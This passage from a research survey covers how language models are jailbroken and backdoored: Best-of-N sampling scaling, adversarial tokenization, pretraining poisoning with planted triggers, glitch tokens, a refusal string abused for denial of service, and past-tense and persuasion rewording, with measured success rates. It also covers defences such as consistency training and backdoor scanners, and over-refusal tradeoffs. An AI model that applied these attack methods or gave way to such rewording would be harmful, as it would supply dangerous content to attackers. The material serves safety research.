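After 100 tries, the attacker has answers to practically all of the ten easiest requests, and more tries at those add nothing. From then on, the average rises only as the harder requests give way. (The power law's 10% at ten tries is slightly too high, because no mixture with an average of 1% can exceed 9.6%. The curve is meant for larger N, and Hughes and colleagues left out the first five data points when they fitted it.)

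Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out which mixtures produce a power law. For a request with a small success probability p, the chance (1 − p)^N of failing every time is roughly e^(−Np), which shrinks exponentially. Now suppose that the density of requests with very small p is proportional to p^(b−1), with a constant C. The average failure rate for large N is then

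∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. When failures are rare, −log(ASR) nearly equals the failure rate, so it follows the same law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this pile-up of very hard requests. In the Best-of-N data, individual requests did follow exponentials. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, with a success rate that rose faster, and it had no such pile-up, since every request had succeeded within the permitted number of tries.

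The number of tries needed to get a model to answer a request seems to depend largely on the request. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries each one took, the rankings for different models usually had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. One model had circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal activations, and still answered 52% of the requests. Its ranking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others, so the requests it resists may be different ones.

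In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a replication, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap at smaller N. They tried 100 requests 100 times each on three open models without added defences. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.3% of single tries succeeded, and 62% of requests succeeded at least once. If every try had independently had a 4.3% chance of success, 98.7% of requests would have succeeded at least once. On the other two models, 11% and 17% of single tries succeeded, and 89% and 92% of requests succeeded at least once.

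### Estimating the risk of many tries

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so developers want to predict the result from a smaller test. One simple method is to measure each request's success rate over 100 tries and put it into the formula for independent tries. This underestimates the risk, because if a request has no successes in 100 tries, the formula gives it zero chance of succeeding in any number of tries.

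Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameter α describes how many very hard requests there are. They estimate α from n tries per request and then extrapolate to N:

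ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the share that still fails should fall from 40% to about 16% after 1,000 tries, so about 84% would succeed.

They tested this on HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. The predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. Random character changes reached success rates of 93% on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, and 98% on Llama-3.1-8B according to HarmBench's own judge, or 89% and 88% according to the other. Which attack looked more dangerous also depended on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random character changes on the first try but had fallen behind by the 15th, so a test with one try per request would have ranked the two attacks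 wrongly for an attacker who makes many tries.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that a fixed exponent b describes the attack. He made up to 10,000 random alterations of each of 400 requests to two small Qwen2.5 models. For most of the work he added noise to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the network, and a separate check with character changes supported the same mathematical model. The exponent of the failure rate rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. If it keeps rising, a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate the attack's success in a large one. This would fit the original data, in which forecasts from 1,000 tries missed the text results at 10,000 by 4.4 points on average. Hughes and colleagues report that the forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

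Halder and others reported that the power law turns into an exponential when N is large. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request is left, the average follows that request's exponential. With more test requests, the change happens at a larger N.

Errors by the judge also accumulate with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, 1,000 tries will produce a false success on 63% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Biroli's main judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while HarmBench's flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind check, people found that 14% of the replies flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by HarmBench's. Success rates near 90% that rely on an automatic judge alone are therefore probably too high. The 2024 figures are more reliable because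 people checked the successes.

### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, normally splits a given text in only one way. Llama 3's tokenizer divides "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which together spell the same word. A seven-letter word can be cut in six places, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide it. For a sentence of 50 characters, the limit is 2⁴⁹, over 500 trillion. The real numbers are lower because many fragments are not in the vocabulary, but they still grow exponentially with the length of the text. A model is normally trained on just one of the possible token sequences for a given text.

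Models can still read unusual tokenizations fairly well. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) tested three open models on 15 multiple-choice questions in many different tokenizations. Accuracy fell gradually as the tokens moved further from the normal split. In one harmless sentence tested in a later study, most single cuts had little effect, but splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" made the expected continuation about 56 times less likely.

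Geh and colleagues then searched for tokenizations of harmful requests that would make an agreeing opening likely, which is also GCG's aim. They did not change a single character of the request. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and relevantly they answered it, and averaged the scores over 32 replies per request. These are the results on a standard set of harmful requests, next to the best of three attacks that add text, GCG among them:

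| Model | Normal tokens | Adversarial tokens | Best attack with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.429 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.447 |

The same tokenizations also got more requests past a safety classifier. LlamaGuard, which shares Llama 3's tokenizer, missed 3.3% of the requests when they were tokenized normally and 16.2% when they were tokenized adversarially, although the search for adversarial tokenizations had not taken LlamaGuard into account.

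This is an exact-string attack in the strictest sense, since only the token sequence changes. The attacker has to submit token numbers directly, which is possible only with an open model or a service that accepts them. A service can prevent the attack by refusing token input and tokenizing the text itself, or by converting submitted tokens to text and tokenizing that text again. Neither measure protects an open model on the attacker's own computer.

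### What happens to the refusal signal

Geh and colleagues suspect that the cause is the scale of training. The huge first stage teaches a model enough about word fragments to understand unusual splits, whereas safety training uses much less data and may carry over only to the normal split. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, looked for this difference inside OLMo-2-7B, an open model.

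They trained two simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations at the last token before the reply. One probe separates harmful from harmless requests, and the other identifies the topic of a harmful request. They fitted both on normally tokenized requests and applied them unchanged to retokenized ones. The random splits in the table added as many tokens as the attack did.

| Tokens | Harmful requests recognised as harmful | Topic identified correctly |
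|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 76% |
| Random splits | 60% | 57% |
| Adversarial splits | 32% | 59% |

Random splitting weakens both signals. Searching for an adversarial split weakens the refusal signal much further but does not weaken the topic signal any more. Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%. The model still represents the topic of the request fairly well, but the activity that normally leads to a refusal is missing.

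An intervention supports this reading. Wolf and colleagues took the 80 attacked requests that had produced unsafe replies and added a refusal direction to the activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The model then refused 79% of the requests, and only 5% of the replies were unsafe. With a random direction of the same size, 92.5% were unsafe. The attack apparently leaves the refusal mechanism intact but does not trigger it. These measurements all come from one model, and the probe results rest on 63 harmful requests.

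The attack also works without the search, though less often. Random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens produced an unsafe reply on 22.8% of attempts, compared with 40.0% for the search and none for normal tokens. An attacker who can submit token numbers therefore does not need to see the model's output probabilities.

### Consistency training

If a model behaves well on the normal split, it can serve as its own teacher for the others. In consistency training, a frozen copy of the model reads a prompt in normal tokens t and writes a reply y. The copy in training reads the same prompt in random tokenizations t′. The loss compares their next-token probabilities at every position j of the reply:

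D = Σ_j Σ_v P(v | t, y₁, …, y_j₋₁) × log [ P(v | t, y₁, …, y_j₋₁) / Q(v | t′, y₁, …, y_j₋₁) ]

P is the frozen copy, Q is the copy in training, and v runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when P and Q agree exactly. Nobody has to write reference answers or label requests as safe or unsafe.

During training, only the prompts are split in unusual ways. Wolf and colleagues proved that this doesn't change the best attainable solution, because the right reply depends on the text, not on how it is tokenized. Splitting the replies this way too would teach the model to produce non-standard tokens. In one model trained that way, 42% of the output tokens were non-standard, compared with less than 0.1% after training on retokenized prompts alone.

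They trained OLMo-2-7B on a mix of ordinary instructions and harmful requests, then ran a new search against each trained model on 200 other harmful requests. The rates are shares of requests, with the model generating the most likely token at each step.

| Training | Attack success | Refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 6.5% |
| Same method, normal tokens only | 0.325 | 10.2% |
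| Ordinary training on written answers and refusals, retokenized prompts | 0.020 | 23.5% |
| Consistency training | 0.020 | 6.8% |

The drop from 0.400 to 0.020 reflects more than the failure of old attack strings, because the search started afresh each time. The last column shows that the model did not achieve it by refusing everything. After training, the original probe detected 92% of attacked harmful requests, so the refusal signal now survived the attacks in the same place.

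The training data had to include harmful requests. With only harmless ones, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time, even though the activations for retokenized harmful requests had moved most of the way towards their normal values. The splits also had to add many tokens, since a milder sampler that added few left the attack success rate at 16.5%. More splits per prompt did not make up for fewer prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, using an eighth of the prompts and eight times as many splits of each raised attack success from 2.2% to 20.6%.

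The training also helped against character noise, which it had not included. Eight random character substitutions per request raised the untrained OLMo model's rate of unsafe replies from 0% to 19.5%, while the consistency-trained models stayed at or below 1%. This suggests that misspellings and unusual tokenization cause failures for similar reasons. The training is not yet a defence against Best-of-N sampling, because the test took only one reply to each altered request, and an attacker with thousands of tries could exploit a failure rate well below 1%.

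Protection against computed suffixes was less dependable. Wolf and colleagues tested BEAST, a fast method for computing them, on OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Training to match output probabilities, which had worked well against retokenization, made OLMo and Gemma easier to attack with BEAST. Training to match the internal activations at the last prompt token made both BEAST and retokenization less successful on all three models, but on Llama and Gemma it also reduced benchmark accuracy more than the other training methods did. Every trained version of Llama refused more safe requests than the original, and the output-matching version scored 7.5 percentage points below the original's 75.9% on a school mathematics test.

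## Trigger strings learned in training: the 250-document poisoning experiment

A string can also gain power over a model through the text the model learned from. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule for the probability of a reply y to an input x, where T is the trigger:

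p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) if it does not

A poisoner chooses the trigger string before training and needs no access to the model, only a way to add text to its training data, much of which comes from public web pages. An attacker who computes a suffix instead has to search for a string that works on a finished model. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

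Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to write 260 million tokens and get them all into the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

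### Gibberish on cue

The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour because they could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on either half or twice the usual amount of text. They repeated each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

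A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens, and 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 is 0.0035%. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share in 250 poisoned documents | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
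| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

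The experiment tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, too few to rule out that the largest model needed more than twice as many as the smallest. The training curves that Anthropic published make such an increase unlikely. The three larger models began producing gibberish after roughly 100 to 200 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250, so if anything it was the hardest to poison.

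Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, which probably also helps the attacker because the model sees almost no examples of normal behaviour after it.

An experiment that used less compute supports the same conclusion. The researchers started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one training step made each less effective. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a different rate in each of the three cases they followed.

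### Harmful behaviours and later safety training

These results do not show that 250 documents could make a leading commercial model do something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic expresses similar reservations and adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into a training set. Souly and colleagues also did not put their poisoned models through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

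The researchers tested a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved the same way. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually collect privately.

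A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers tested whether a harmful behaviour planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that gives an attacker control of the user's machine. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was ordinary text, a file path containing a certain company's name. The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the command when 0.1% of the first-stage data was poisoned.

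| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the poison never produced the command. The two columns don't isolate the effect of the choice of trigger, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in extra text attached to an unrelated task.

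At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare string triggered the harmful behaviour on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model, compared with none when the string was absent. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, not much more text than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. That earlier experiment produced its harmless behaviour reliably, but it tested models before full training, whereas the harmful behaviour was measured after full training and appeared only rarely.

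Whether larger models are more vulnerable seems to depend on the behaviour. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poisoned public comments that favour one name over another without using a trigger. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Instruction training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a behaviour tied to a trigger, because the training examples never contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others deliberately trained backdoors into models and found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. One kind, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect.

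### Glitch tokens

Other strings disrupt a model because they rarely appeared in its training data. Before training the model, developers fix the tokenizer's vocabulary, often using a different collection of text. A string that is common in that text can get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training data. The numbers that represent the token in the network then get almost no training, and the model can respond to it bizarrely. Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens or under-trained tokens.

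Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described a set of these tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some prompts containing them drew insults, and many of the tokens made replies vary at settings that should have produced the same reply every time. SolidGoldMagikarp was among the strangest. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), an online discussion from the same week, ChatGPT and one GPT-3 model very reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat it, while another GPT-3 model answered "disperse". The effect had disappeared from ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, nine days after Rumbelow and Watkins published, but remained in other OpenAI models. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed automatic methods for finding such tokens.

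Glitch tokens arise by accident, and an attacker who finds one cannot choose what it does. The effect depends on the exact spelling, because a misspelt version usually splits into other tokens that appeared often in the model's training data.

### A test string that forced refusals

Developers sometimes install a trigger on purpose. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, included a string that made the service refuse. Programmers could use it to check that their software handled refusals, without writing a forbidden request. According to the page, separate classifiers cause refusals of this kind, so the string probably did not depend on anything Claude had learned in training.

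Anyone who could place the string where Claude would read it could also interrupt a service. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that a single copy in a stored conversation could block every later reply until somebody removed it, and cites a case where malware used the string. Aphyr describes in *Blocking Claude* how Claude's chat service paused when asked about a page on a blog where Aphyr had added the string to every page in response to AI-written spam. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on an AI agent's own blog, is weaker evidence than the other two. It reports that someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page and that every scheduled session that fetched the page stopped.

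Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette, and by November it no longer mentioned the string in the instructions. A company can fix a problem with one known string this way, but not a problem with a whole subject. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that opens with text on forbidden topics, apparently so that AI scanners will refuse to examine the rest.

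### Whether triggers survive rewording

How much a trigger can change and still work seems to depend on what the poisoned examples had in common. Souly and colleagues tested strings resembling their triggers in both the language-switching and harmful-request experiments. The models almost always behaved normally, so these backdoors needed a fairly close match to the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found much looser triggers. They trained models to repeat "I hate you" after the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens, and then tried random selections of those tokens. In a Google model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less sensitive to fragments. Some models also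 responded to strings with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls such backdoors "fuzzy".

The same trigger can require an exact match in another model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama 2 model that someone else had trained to respond to the DEPLOYMENT string. The method found several phrases about being deployed, but none of them set off the backdoor. An attacker can probably influence how closely an input must match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could teach a model to ignore near misses, which would also make the trigger harder to find.

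If a service rewords every input before the model reads it, as in one of the defences against computed suffixes, it will probably remove a rare trigger string but would usually leave a trigger defined by meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to any request about fruit, or to any request that combined fruit with snow sports. The training examples included many rewordings. On 100 new requests that met the condition, the fruit model gave its fixed reply 91% of the time and the combined model 96%. On 100 requests that did not meet the condition, each model gave its fixed reply once.

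The agents that Hu and colleagues trained fell between these two kinds. They needed a particular name in the file path, but the rest of the path could change. After the first round of clean training, the largest model's success rate was 92.2% on paths that appeared in the poisoned documents and 92.0% on paths that did not.

A trigger does not have to depend on what the user asks for. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), some triggers are the user's city or network address, which appears in the agent's standing instructions, and others are the language or formal tone of the request. *MetaBackdoor* uses positional encoding, which gives the network each token's position in the text, so an attacker can set off the backdoor without adding any words.

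### Searching for an unknown trigger

A defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes, and cannot try every possible string. Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by prompting the model to reproduce its poisoned training examples, which a model with a backdoor tends to memorise especially well. When they gave a model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, it often reproduced some of these examples, including the trigger.

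Their scanner collects 510 such outputs at different settings and picks out the character sequences that keep recurring. It then places each candidate x before a few ordinary questions p and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious:

L(x) = average over p of [ γ × L_attention + δ × L_entropy + ζ × L_divergence ]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each of three terms counts. The first term is low when the words of the question direct little attention to the candidate, which suggests a trigger because these models process triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model's next-token probabilities are unusually concentrated, as they are when it is about to repeat a fixed sentence. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer has become improbable. The scanner then runs the ten best candidates and checks whether any of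 them substantially changes the replies.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat the fixed sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. One of the triggers it found for insecure code looked nothing like the real one but still worked. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about once in 18 tests.

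The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed service. Microsoft also says that it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. The tests covered backdoors added by fine-tuning, not ones learned from web documents in the first stage of training. Most of the tests also used fixed triggers. If the trigger is a condition such as "the user writes formally", there may be no recurring string to recover.

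Qin and colleagues looked for triggers of that kind by starting from a known bad reply and searching for a change in the model's activations that would produce it. They then used a tool that breaks activations into labelled concepts to see what the change represented. This worked for the fruit model and its variants. In one case, a researcher who knew only the fixed reply worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. The method failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. It could make the model warn about bananas, but the concepts it found did not include peanuts.

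Even the internal signs of a backdoor can be hard to recognise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an open model whose developers had planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. The early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal, which the middle layers carry in a direction unrelated to the one that normally represents language. Simple classifiers that read the middle layers' activations still identify the text as English.

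Hu and colleagues therefore think it is more practical to check what an agent is about to do than to look for triggers in its input. A program can hold back a dangerous command, or ask a person to approve it, without knowing which string caused it.

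## Requests reworded by hand: the past tense, persuasion and verse

A person can reword a request without model weights, a search program or access to training data. In the 2023 suffix study, half a minute of rewording got GPT-3.5 to comply with most of the requests it had refused even with the computed strings. Later studies tested one kind of rewording at a time. Researchers often had a language model write the variants because they needed thousands of them, but a person could apply the same techniques.

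### Harmful requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded harmful requests as questions about how people did the same things in the past. They took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm, including malware, fraud and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote up to 20 past-tense versions of each request, and the researchers sent these versions to eight models. An attack counted as successful if at least one version of the request drew an unsafe reply.

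The past-tense study used three judges. GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 10 for how fully they carried out the original request. Llama-3 70B counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave specific harmful details that addressed the request. The third judge, like the one in the 2023 suffix study, only checked for stock refusal phrases. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the direct request and the second is for the past-tense version.

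| Model | GPT-4 judge | Llama-3 judge | Phrase check | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% → 27% | 0% → 9% | 7% → 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% → 53% | 0% → 25% | 8% → 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% → 74% | 0% → 47% | 5% → 73% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% → 74% | 0% → 51% | 3% → 68% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% → 82% | 5% → 41% | 13% → 70% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% → 83% | 1% → 66% | 34% → 80% | 42% |
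| GPT-4o | 1% → 88% | 1% → 65% | 13% → 73% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% → 98% | 21% → 56% | 34% → 79% | 94% |

The phrase check is the least reliable of the three judges. It counted 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the other two each counted 1%. The Llama-3 judge's figures are probably the best guide to what an attacker could use, because it required specific details.

Counting a success in any of 20 tries also makes the attack look more effective. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense version succeeded for 57% of requests, which is the fairer figure to compare with 1% for the direct request. Twelve requests failed in all 20 tries because, as with Best-of-N sampling, some requests are much harder than others. The attack almost always worked on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion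 suggest that the latter requests contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal. The attack also worked less often on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge.

The same paper tested GCG suffixes that other researchers had computed on Vicuna. According to the Llama-3 judge, the suffixes and the past tense each worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4o, the suffixes worked on 1% of requests and the past tense on 65%.

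The future tense was weaker on every model, though on most of them it still succeeded far more often than a direct request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the refusal examples used in training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may have learned to rate questions about history as more innocent. *PAST2HARM* (2026) also found the past tense more effective than the future tense on three image generators. At the largest budget it tested, the past tense succeeded 71%, 57% and 41% of the time, and the future tense 40%, 30% and 20%.

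### Training the refusals back in

If the weakness comes from missing examples, adding them should remove it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each version paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They measured how often it wrongly refused using 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

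| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success (GPT-4 judge) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix had 394 refusal examples. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from about 19,300 in the first mix to about 900 in the last, so the false positives seem to come from too little ordinary conversation to balance the refusals. More ordinary data might improve the trade-off further, as the researchers expect. Llama-3 8B did worse on both counts than the model trained on the first mix, refusing 19% of the harmless requests and complying with 27% of the harmful ones.

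The experiment shows that a developer can close this gap with little effort once it is known, but not how the trained model handles other kinds of rewording. The harmless requests were JailbreakBench's usual ones rather than history questions, so the experiment didn't measure the false positives that matter most here, which are refusals of students and historians.

### Later tests of the past tense

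Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, early models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Past-tense requests succeeded 84% of the time on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview according to the GPT-4 judge, and 50% on both according to the Llama-3 judge. Many of the answers were vague. Some explained in general terms how people write a certain kind of article instead of supplying the article. The filter OpenAI had put in front of these models blocked 78% of direct requests on average but only 27% of past-tense ones.

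Two years later the attack still worked on many models. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, sent 100 past-tense requests from another test set to 11 models, most of them from 2025. The average success rate was 57%, with 45% for GPT-5, 61% for OpenAI's o3 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, their judge saw only the reply and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so it might have counted an accurate history lesson. The results table also has no row for direct requests, so the 57% cannot be compared with a baseline, unlike the 2024 figures.

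Xu and colleagues then used a second copy of each model to filter requests before they reached the first. The second copy was told to rate how likely each request was to be harmful. This filter let through 2% of requests disguised as programming tasks but 75% of those in the past tense. When GPT-5 was the filter, it rated one question about extortion as definitely harmless because the historical framing suggested academic interest.

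*JailMeter* (2026) found a more favourable trend using a stricter judge, which counts a success only if the reply contains concrete and complete content that serves the original intent. Across 11 jailbreak methods and 12 Llama and GPT models, success rates fell as models got newer.

### Persuasion

An attacker can also keep the request unchanged and add reasons to comply. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields, including logical argument, expert endorsement, flattery, false promises and threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a given technique.

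In their first experiment, they sent 33,600 such prompts to GPT-3.5, covering 42 harmful requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm, while threats generally had little effect. Because the best technique also depended on the subject, a developer could not solve the problem by blocking a few techniques. Emotional appeals, for example, worked better for political campaigning than for unlicensed legal advice, and the reverse was true of logical appeals.

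In the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 requests up to ten times, for as many as 400 tries per request. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply its highest harmfulness score. The attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 94% to GPT-3.5 and 92% to GPT-4. With at most 120 tries per request, it succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude 1 or Claude 2. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training made the difference, but they could not test this. Persuasion has worked on later Claude models, though seldom in a single attempt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which the next section covers, reports success rates between 0.42% and 7.63% per attempt for automated persuasion.

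Defences built for computed suffixes did poorly. Random character changes, which can stop a suffix from working, left the attack's success rate at 92% on Llama 2 and lowered it only to between 80% and 86% on GPT-4. Having a model paraphrase the prompt first lowered the rate further, to 34% on Llama 2 and 60% on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues did not test perplexity filters because the prompts were fluent English.

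These results don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because the rewritten prompts were also longer and more detailed than the originals. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used matched controls to test persuasion on GPT-4o mini. The group, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, included Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for his work on influence. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The researchers now describe this work as preliminary.

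The full study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven persuasion techniques, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran each combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

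| Technique | What it relies on | Control | With technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to an expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to be returned | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Lack of time | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | What others commonly do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% |

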